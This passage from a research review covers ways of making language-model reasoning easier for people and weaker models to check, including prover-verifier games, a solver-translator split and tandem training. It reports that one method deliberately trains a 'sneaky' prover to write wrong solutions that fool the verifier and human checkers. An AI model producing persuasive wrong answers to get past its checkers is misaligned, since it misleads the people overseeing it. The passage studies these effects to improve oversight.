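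None of these ratings measures comprehension or accuracy. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. The confidence result would also no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the nine ratings the researchers tested. Seven participants felt more cautious with Hippo and seven felt less cautious, including one who trusted the response more after working on the reasoning.

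Participants rarely edited the tree unless Hippo asked them a question. One said that repeated requests for confirmation made the model seem less capable. Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that are similar in meaning to each sentence of the answer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't show which reasoning caused the model to write a sentence.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

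A developer can also change the reasoning itself by rewarding a model for solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. Their method repeats these steps:

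1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The ideal result meets two conditions. Under completeness, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Under soundness, the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a comparable prover could write. The reward for the prover is

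reward = *c* × *r* × *v* if *v* > 0, and −1 otherwise

Here *v* is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem, *c* is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and *r* is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A convincing solution with *v* = 0.5 therefore earns 0.5 if it is correct and the role is helpful, or if it is wrong and the role is sneaky. Otherwise it loses 0.5.

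The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the model trained with rewards only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. After training with the verifier, the model solved substantially more problems than it had before either kind of training, and the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as its original ones.

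But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a drop in accuracy the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% for the first model and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers.

The method also teaches a model to write wrong solutions that are hard to catch. In a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, contractors became less accurate at judging these solutions as training went on. A verifier that used a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to follow.

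### Later work on legibility

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier while keeping the same answer. Using small, older models, they tested this on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
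| One model trained for both, as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but the translation is a post-hoc explanation and may not be faithful in the sense used earlier. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator would normally have argued for those wrong answers too. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on human readers, so it is unknown whether this misleads people. They report only that the text became shorter and more structured.

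Shorter text may not be easier for a weaker checker to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models progressively longer portions of a stronger model's trace and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The trace's "transfer utility" is the average of these success rates. If a small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 100% at the end, the average is 55%.

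Among 12 models, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate and had the least redundant traces, but it came 11th on transfer utility, which measures how well a trace guides a weaker model. Kimi K2 Thinking came first, although its traces were among the longest and most redundant. Overall, accuracy and transfer utility were only weakly negatively related (−0.39). The test used only traces that led to right answers, so it doesn't measure how well a trace exposes a mistake.

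In another approach, a weaker "junior" model takes over part of the reasoning during training, so the stronger model earns its reward only if the junior can continue from what it wrote. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) introduced the method, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applied it to competition mathematics. Working alone, the stronger model performed as well as one with standard training, and it kept nearly all of that performance when the junior did half the reasoning. This suggests that training for legibility need not reduce performance, at least when the reader is another model. The 2026 paper measures legibility by how well the junior predicts the stronger model's reasoning, which may not match what helps a person.

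### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Reading time | Missed errors | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive steps (Zhou and colleagues) | No reliable change | Fewer | Not measured |
| Map of a trace (*ReTrace*) | No reliable change | No gain on easy questions | No clear change |
| Editable tree (Pang and colleagues) | Not compared | Not measured | Confidence rose, accuracy unknown |
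| Training with a verifier (Kirchner and colleagues) | Less than after training for correct answers alone | Fewer, under a time limit | Not measured |

The best evidence that these displays help is for catching errors, and it comes from short mathematics solutions. No remedy in the table clearly reduces misplaced confidence. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence addressed that problem most directly of the changes tested earlier, and two-sided explanations may have reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Summaries are shorter than full traces, but they raised trust without improving scores.

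Interactive displays also have a cost of their own, since Fok and Weld note that they often take more time and effort to use.

These displays may also help less outside an experiment. Zhou and colleagues told students to look for errors, whereas people using a chatbot usually just want an answer. Pang and colleagues studied 16 people who used chatbots at least weekly. Nine said they rarely looked at the reasoning, and two said they never did. Reasoning that appears only on demand probably wouldn't help such users much.
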